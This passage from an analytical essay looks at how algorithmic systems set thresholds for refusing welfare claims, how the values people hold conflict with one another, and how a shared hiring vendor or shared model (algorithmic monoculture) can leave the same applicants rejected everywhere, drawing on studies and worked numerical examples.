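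The two rating models agreed only moderately with each other, and a general survey question about divorce only roughly indicates what people would advise a friend in an unhappy marriage. It is also debatable whether such a gap is a fault. The largest gap concerned women's careers after marriage, and closing it would mean more often advising a woman to give up her job because her neighbours think she should.

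Telling a model where someone lives doesn't reliably bring its answers closer to those of local people. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models and measured the distance between each model's answers and local people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, naming the user's country in the prompt reduced the distance only from 0.343 to 0.336, while asking the model to predict how a person from that country would answer reduced it to 0.270. For the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, naming the user's country slightly increased the distance.

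Some distance between a model's answers and local views is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match a divided public. But three of the four models moved further from local views when the researchers asked in the local language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) also found that models' political neutrality changes with the language of the prompt, though no language has a fixed lean. Companies have released newer models since most of these tests, but an agency that uses one would still need to submit the same claim in each language its claimants speak and compare the decisions.

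### Conflicts within one person

The agency could ask people which decisions they want and set the threshold to match, but their answers depend heavily on the question. In *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?*, Jilke and Bell surveyed 2,250 Americans about easing the paperwork for benefits. On average, participants would accept 192 ineligible recipients to let 1,000 more eligible people receive help.

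Jilke and Bell present this as tolerance of fraud, but in the formula it implies that one wrong payment is about as bad as five wrongful exclusions, which gives a threshold of 0.16 (192/1,192). The inference is rough because losing a benefit over paperwork differs from being accused of fraud. Republicans accepted 3 ineligible recipients when the survey used the term "welfare" and 107 when it used "unemployment insurance", so it is hard to tell which number reflects their real values.

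A person may also hold values that conflict with each other. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having separate priorities, each with its own ranking of possible rules. For any choice between two decisions, the model adds up the support for each decision separately.

Suppose two residents answer a survey on whether the agency should refuse a claim with a score of 0.7. One cares a great deal about both fraud and eviction, so her support is 0.40 for refusing and 0.35 for paying. The other hardly cares, and her support is 0.02 and 0.01. The first is torn and the second is indifferent, but if both have to choose, the result may be two votes for refusal. If asked again, the first resident could easily give the opposite answer.

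Questions about single cases can't capture some priorities. For example, a resident may want the agency not to burden delivery riders more than other claimants. Whether it should refuse one rider then depends on how it treats everyone else, which she can't tell from the question. Flanigan and Si prove that surveys made up of such questions can miss these priorities completely, however many cases people judge.

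They suggest asking people directly about their priorities and letting them say when they are undecided. In their simulations, a program that could use these reports of indecision needed considerably fewer questions to learn what a person wanted. The proofs show what these surveys can miss, but they can't establish how often real people's priorities get lost.

### The case for local rules, and its limits

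Diaz and Madaio argue against using one measure of success for everyone. As a system reaches more people, it reaches more communities, some of which will want incompatible things, so a single measure is less likely to suit them all. The measure that developers choose will probably suit the groups best represented in their data. Diaz and Madaio therefore favour smaller systems designed for particular places.

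Their argument is about language models trained on ever larger datasets, but it also applies to the agency. A system for one town might fit its residents' values fairly closely, but a national system makes the same compromise in every town, so a northern claimant can't avoid it by applying at another office.

Local thresholds conflict with another value, equal treatment. Two claimants with the same score of 0.7 would get different decisions because they live on opposite sides of a regional border. Many people would find that worse than a national threshold they consider slightly wrong. If national taxes fund the benefit, southern taxpayers would also help pay for fraud that the north had chosen to tolerate.

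Local discretion can also shelter prejudice. Kentucky judges were less likely to follow the state's bail recommendation in places with more Black defendants, and they might have described this as responding to local conditions.

Well-meant local decisions can produce a bad overall result. Suppose the north refuses 30% of claims and the south 10%, but within each region riders are refused at the same rate as other claimants. If most riders live in the north, they could still be refused more often overall than other claimants.

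| | Riders | Riders refused | Other claimants | Others refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 9,000 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 300 |
| South | 1,000 | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |
| Country | 10,000 | 2,800 (28%) | 10,000 | 1,200 (12%) |

Each region treats the two groups equally, yet the country as a whole refuses riders more than twice as often as other claimants, a disparity no regional office could discover from its own files.

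Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, simulated this kind of problem with a small public dataset of Boston housing. Their model predicted whether homes in an area were worth more than the median. Its two social goals were to keep its predictions independent of the area's racial make-up and property tax rate. The researchers split the areas into two groups and compared three approaches. In the table, a higher number for a goal means a worse result.

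| Approach | Racial goal | Tax goal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all areas | 6.65 | 3.40 | 45% |
| Local deciders correct some wrong predictions | 7.99 | 3.56 | 55% |
| Local deciders pursue the social goals in their own group | 5.94 | 3.88 | 48% |

Local corrections made the predictions more accurate but worsened outcomes on both social goals. When local decision-makers pursued the goals separately, they did better on one and worse on the other. Both results fit the argument that people can't reach a national goal with only local information.

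The simulation is weak evidence of how large the problem is. Most of the differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The single policy was right only 45% of the time, while a coin toss would be right about half the time. The experiment also included no real caseworkers with knowledge of a case. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose a sensible remedy, which is to show local deciders up-to-date national totals so that the northern office could see that its refusals affected mainly riders.

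### Ways to choose the rule

Local thresholds work best when a region has its own elected government and bears the consequences of its own mistakes. Even then, some residents won't get the threshold they want. If Britain had been a region in 2006, a rule that suited the 52% would have gone against what the 30% wanted.

A national parliament could set the ratio of harms for everyone, which would preserve equal treatment and let voters remove the people who chose the rule. But a law that only tells an agency to prevent fraud leaves the ratio to whoever configures the software. Green's proposal for democratic approval would settle the matter only if the agency told legislators how many honest people the system would refuse at each threshold. Claimants are also a minority and can be outvoted, as Dutch parents learned when politicians demanded tougher enforcement.

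Voting requires a method of combining the answers, and the method can matter as much as the answers. Suppose five residents think a wrongful refusal is 1, 1, 2, 4 and 100 times as bad as a missed fraud.

| Method | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Average the five ratios | 0.96 |
| Average the ratios turned round (how bad a missed fraud is, compared with a wrongful refusal) | 0.64 |
| Average the five thresholds | 0.69 |
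| Take the middle resident's threshold | 0.67 |

Averaging the ratios lets one resident with extreme views nearly decide the result. Using the middle threshold avoids this, because she can't move it by exaggerating. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that the middle option also beats every alternative in a head-to-head vote, provided that everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. But this method ignores how much each person has at stake, so a tenant who could lose her home counts the same as someone who will never make a claim.

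Deliberation can correct some of this by letting people hear from claimants and study the consequences before they decide. Organisers should show them totals as well as single cases. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes a Finnish survey on traveller screening in which each participant judged a total result, such as three wanted criminals found and twenty innocent passengers flagged. A panel on benefits should also include current claimants, since the British study suggests that other people misjudge claimants' views even when they try hard.

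Taking part in a system's design doesn't always give people control over it. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a project in which 30 community organisations helped to train a model that generates images of public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas, which workshops reduced to six criteria, and majority votes on pairs of images then guided the training. Many comparisons ended without a preference, and Mushkani warns that forcing these into a choice can hide disagreement. Mushkani considers such simplification acceptable if the system has a limited scope, its developers record their reasons and any dissent, and the people affected can appeal or have the categories revised.

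The remaining option is decision support, where the system supplies the score and a local caseworker decides. She can consider facts the score leaves out, but she also applies her own threshold, which nobody has approved and which may differ from a colleague's. In *Designing for Disagreement*, Ng (2026) suggests a compromise for robots that must choose whom to help first. An authority approves a short list of priorities, local staff choose one for a set period, the robot tells people which one applies, and anyone can contest the result. A benefits office could similarly choose between two approved thresholds and publish its choice. Ng's design is untested, and letting each office choose would still treat claimants unequally.

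For a benefit funded by national taxes, it is probably best for parliament to set the ratio after a deliberation that includes claimants. Caseworkers would then decide what happened in each case, but not how bad a wrongful refusal is.

### When not to automate on a large scale

Four tests can help to identify systems that shouldn't apply one rule to a whole population.

| Test | How to check | Refusals at the benefits agency |
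|---|---|---|
| Is the dispute about ends? | See whether people still disagree when they accept the same facts | Yes, the regions weigh the two errors differently |
| Has no legitimate body settled it? | Look for a decision on the ratio itself by people answerable to those affected | Yes, officials chose the threshold |
| Are people unable to opt out? | Look for another provider, or a human decision without a penalty | Yes, no other agency pays the benefit |
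| Is the harm hard to undo? | Ask whether a successful appeal would restore what the person lost | Yes, if the claimant loses her home |

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the agency shouldn't automate refusals across the country, even if its system is more accurate than its staff. Accuracy can't justify imposing one side's answer to a dispute about values on people who can neither leave nor recover what they lose. A single "no" makes the case against automating much weaker. If people disagree only about how many late wage reports are fraudulent, the agency can investigate a sample. If parliament has set the ratio openly, the losing side has had its say and can campaign to change it. A customer who dislikes her bank's fraud filter may be able to move to another bank, though that helps less if the other banks use the same vendor's model.

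The tests also apply to people following a rulebook. If every caseworker has to refuse claims that score above 0.67, the agency imposes the same compromise by hand. Relabeling the system as decision support does not help if caseworkers nearly always follow the score.

A system that fails the tests can still decide some claims automatically. The north would refuse claims that score above 0.8, and the south would refuse those above 0.5. Both would pay the 955,000 claims a year that score below 0.5, so the system can pay those without favoring either region. The regions disagree only about claims that score between 0.5 and 0.8, which number fewer than 45,000. The disputed range would be wider if it also had to account for people whose survey answers imply a threshold of 0.16.

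More evidence can settle many disputed claims even when people still disagree about values. Suppose a caseworker phones the employer of a claimant who scored 0.7 and learns that the firm reports wages late. If this finding is four times as likely for an honest claimant as for a fraudulent one, the probability of fraud falls from 70% to about 37%, and both regions would pay her.

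## When many institutions use the same system

The benefits agency applies one rule to a whole country because no other agency pays the benefit. Employers and lenders can also end up applying one rule, without anyone planning it, if they all buy their software from the same company. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. By May 2023, more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies used hiring software from a single vendor, HireVue, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

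### Two employers and three applicants

Suppose two employers have one job each, and the same three people apply to both. Ana would be worth 100 to either employer, Ben 60 and Cal 0. The employers choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

If both employers use a shared ranking of Ana, Cal, Ben, they hire Ana and Cal, whichever employer chooses first. One mistake in the ranking keeps Ben out of both jobs. If one employer instead uses its own ranking of Ana, Ben, Cal, it will hire Ben whenever it chooses second.

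Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared ranking can lower the overall quality of the people hired even when it is more accurate. The invented figures below follow their model and show how often, out of 100 times, each method produces each order.

| Order | Employer's own ranking | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cal (correct) | 40 | 43 |
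| Ana, Cal, Ben | 20 | 20 |
| Ben, Ana, Cal | 20 | 20 |
| Ben, Cal, Ana | 8 | 7 |
| Cal, Ana, Ben | 8 | 6 |
| Cal, Ben, Ana | 4 | 4 |

The employers' own rankings contain unrelated errors, while the algorithm gives both employers the same ranking. The next table shows the average value of the person an employer hires.

| | Other employer uses its own ranking | Other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
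| Employer uses its own ranking | 67.1 | 66.4 |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 69.1 | 66.7 |

Each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both adopt it, each averages 66.7, less than the 67.1 they would average if neither did. The first person hired is better than before (79.2 instead of 76.8), but the second is worse (54.2 instead of 57.3). The second hire is worse partly because the employer who chooses first has become better at picking Ana, and partly because the other employer's list now repeats the same mistakes. If the employer who chooses second had used its own ranking while its rival used the algorithm, it would have averaged 56.0.

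The loss here is only about 0.5%, and in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than the employers, and under some assumptions about how errors arise, sharing a ranking makes no difference or even helps. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved for a more general version of the model that when employers choose their methods freely, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable total. That rules out a loss of more than half, though a loss near half would still be very serious.

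### Four million applications screened by one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from the company pymetrics, which screens job applicants using online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. To build a model, pymetrics compared how at least 50 of an employer's current staff played with how random people in its database did. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022.

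The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and people seldom review those. Employers shared 42 of the models, so some applicants got identical scores from two companies. Even where the models differed, pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days.

American regulators use a four-fifths rule to look for "adverse impact". They may investigate if an employer selects one group less than 80% as often as the group it selects most often, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. Across all the applications, the models recommended 52.5% of those from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the rule.

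The researchers then tested each position separately, the method used for a single employer under American guidelines. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and these positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants the figures were 5.3% and 15%. Pooling results across positions can hide such gaps completely. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall recommendation rates for men and women could still be equal.

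The study also counted people whom the models rejected for every position they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. The study compared these rates with a baseline for independent decisions, which multiplies the rejection rates of the positions a person applied to, as if a different, randomly chosen applicant had applied to each one. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. The study used the positions' actual rates, which vary, and found that total rejection was more common than the baseline at every number of applications.

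Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% amounts to about 21 people. The excess over the baseline doesn't prove that the shared vendor was at fault. Ten interviewers who had never met would all reject an unsuitable applicant more often than chance predicts, because they would notice the same weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well, so they can't separate this kind of agreement from shared mistakes.

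They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched the baseline for independent decisions. But the invented applicants differed much less than real ones do. The economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which gave the companies little reason to agree about any of them.

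In a simulation, the team ran 939 of the real applicants through 495 models, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply everywhere. When the simulation limited applicants to positions connected with their earlier applications, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

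The records also don't show which applicants the employers hired, and results from a vendor that uses games may not apply to software that reads CVs. The records are still the best available evidence, because earlier studies could not follow real applicants from one employer's algorithm to another's.

### The objection to one arbitrary rule

Suppose a model's training data includes a few graduates of Williams College who all happened to be bad employees. The model may learn to reject everyone who went there. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, use this example to ask when an arbitrary rule wrongs the people it excludes. They argue that a single employer who follows such a rule is foolish but wrongs nobody, because employers have no general duty to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. (Rejecting someone for her race does wrong her, for other reasons.)

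If every employer follows the rule, the graduate can't get a job anywhere. Creel and Hellman think harm on that scale requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none because it doesn't even help the employers. They add that even an accurate rule may not be justified if the exclusion is severe enough.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of people without work depends on the number of jobs. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) With two jobs and three applicants, one person goes without a job whether or not the employers share a ranking. If nothing is known about how the rankings turn out, each applicant's risk is also the same in both cases. A shared ranking has six possible orders, and Cal comes last in two of them. Two separate rankings have 36 possible combinations, and Cal misses out in 12, so his risk is one in three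 either way.

The arithmetic is right, so a shared algorithm need not leave more people unemployed. But this is a weaker answer to the Williams graduate. She wants a good reason why she in particular is at the bottom of every list, and the fact that somebody else would otherwise be unemployed isn't one.

### What the defenders concede

Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can waste information. Several employers who judge applicants separately use more information between them than one algorithm of similar quality does. This effect explains Kleinberg and Raghavan's result.

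Monoculture can also stop everyone from learning. Suppose the first few people hired from a new training course happen to do badly. If all employers see the same record and choose whoever looks best, they may all stop hiring from the course, even if most of its graduates are excellent. Employers with separate records are less likely to give up on it at the same time. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, separate algorithms found the best candidates more reliably than one ordinary shared algorithm, even though employers competing for the same people had to try some they ranked lower.

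They suggest combining the separate algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. If each score has a typical error of 0.5 and the errors are unrelated, the average of ten scores has a typical error of 0.16 (0.5 divided by the square root of 10). All the institutions then share one ranking, but it uses the information from every algorithm. In their hiring simulations, the combined algorithm chose slightly better applicants than the separate ones did.

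The remedy requires somebody to build and maintain the ten algorithms, and their errors will probably be correlated if they all use the same CVs. If half of the variation in the errors is common to all ten, averaging reduces the typical error only to about 0.37. Averaging also does little for someone whom all the algorithms misjudge.

### Human attention and the number of opportunities

The two sides also disagree about whether being considered by a person has value in itself. Creel argues that an applicant whom software screens out never had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan compare such an applicant to a sports team that misses the playoffs but still had a chance when the season began. They concede that an interview can give someone practice or confidence, but think that reaching a recruiter's desk is worth little to an applicant who doesn't get the job and never learns that their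 application got that far. That seems mostly right for jobs, but it is less convincing when a human reviewer could correct the record, as a caseworker could by phoning the cleaner's employer.

The other disagreement is about whether the number of opportunities is fixed. The number of jobs roughly is, at least in the short run. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) object that looking at one contest at a time makes every gain look like someone else's loss. They want society to create more routes to a good life, and more ways of assessing people for each.

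Benefits are different because an agency can pay everyone who qualifies. Suppose 1,000 honest people each apply for help with rent, heating and childcare, and each programme wrongly refuses 10% of them. The table shows the results if the programmes use three separate systems that make unrelated mistakes, and if they all share one system.

| Wrongful refusals per person | Three separate systems | One shared system |
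|---|---|---|
| None | 729 people | 900 people |
| One | 243 people | 0 |
| Two | 27 people | 0 |
| Three | 1 person | 100 people |

Both arrangements produce 300 wrongful refusals. The shared system harms fewer families, but it leaves all 100 of them with no help, compared with one family under separate systems. Losing all three benefits is probably much more than three times as bad as losing one, because a family that loses only its heating money can often still pay the rent. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about fixed numbers doesn't apply here, because refusing one honest family doesn't free a place for another.

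### What a reviewer inside one institution misses

When the rent, heating and childcare programmes all refuse the same person, the caseworker in each programme sees only one refusal and may find nothing unusual in the file. A random sample of the rent programme's decisions wouldn't reveal the pattern either, because it doesn't include the other two programmes. Similarly, if ten employers each reject the same applicant once, each employer sees only its own rejection.

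To find people whom every employer rejects, an auditor would need to link applicants' records across employers. Bommasani and colleagues could do so because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identifier. They recommend that American agencies use their investigative powers to obtain such data from vendors, and that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access. An auditor looking for racial disparities would also need to analyze each position separately. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software appears to let vendors merge data from several employers, which could hide those disparities.

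An audit of one vendor can still miss part of the problem because, as Creel and Hellman point out, competing companies may train their models on the same data and so reject the same people. Linking records from several vendors would help, but it would also put more personal information in one place.

### Varied models and lotteries

An audit finds the pattern but doesn't change any decisions. One way to change them is for institutions to use different models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, explains that developers can often build many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. But developers tend to copy one another's methods out of habit, which makes their models more alike.

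*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when several models trained on one dataset can avoid making the same mistakes. If a model misjudges an applicant because of random choices made during training, training it again may correct the mistake, and the chance that every version misjudges her shrinks quickly as developers add versions. But if the data contains nobody like her, all the versions may reject her, and only more data will help. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background. A sample of 1,000 qualified applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody with that background. With a sample of 5,000, the chance is under 1%.

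Creel and Hellman propose that the software pick at random, for each decision, from a set of models that perform about equally well, so an applicant whom one model always rejects would sometimes get through. A simpler version is a lottery near the threshold. Suppose ten employers use the same scores and reject everyone below 0.50. An applicant who scores 0.49 is rejected by all ten, though she is barely below the threshold. If each employer instead held a lottery that gave everyone between 0.45 and 0.55 an even chance of passing, her risk of being rejected by all ten would be about one in 1,000. The employers would have to draw separately, since a single draw by the vendor would give her the same result everywhere.

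Under the lottery, an applicant who scores 0.51 loses about half of her passes, and someone whom the model wrongly scores at 0.20 gets no help. The lottery also suits hiring better than benefits decisions. An employer can reasonably choose at random between two equally promising people, but a claimant either qualifies for help with the rent or doesn't, so an agency should send borderline claims to a caseworker.

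An auditor can help choose between these remedies by retraining the model several times and running the rejected applicants through each version. If the versions disagree about an applicant, using varied models or selecting randomly among the models will give her a real chance. If every version rejects her, the auditor needs evidence from outside the model, such as a trial period at work, to find out whether she is unsuitable or the data left out people like her.
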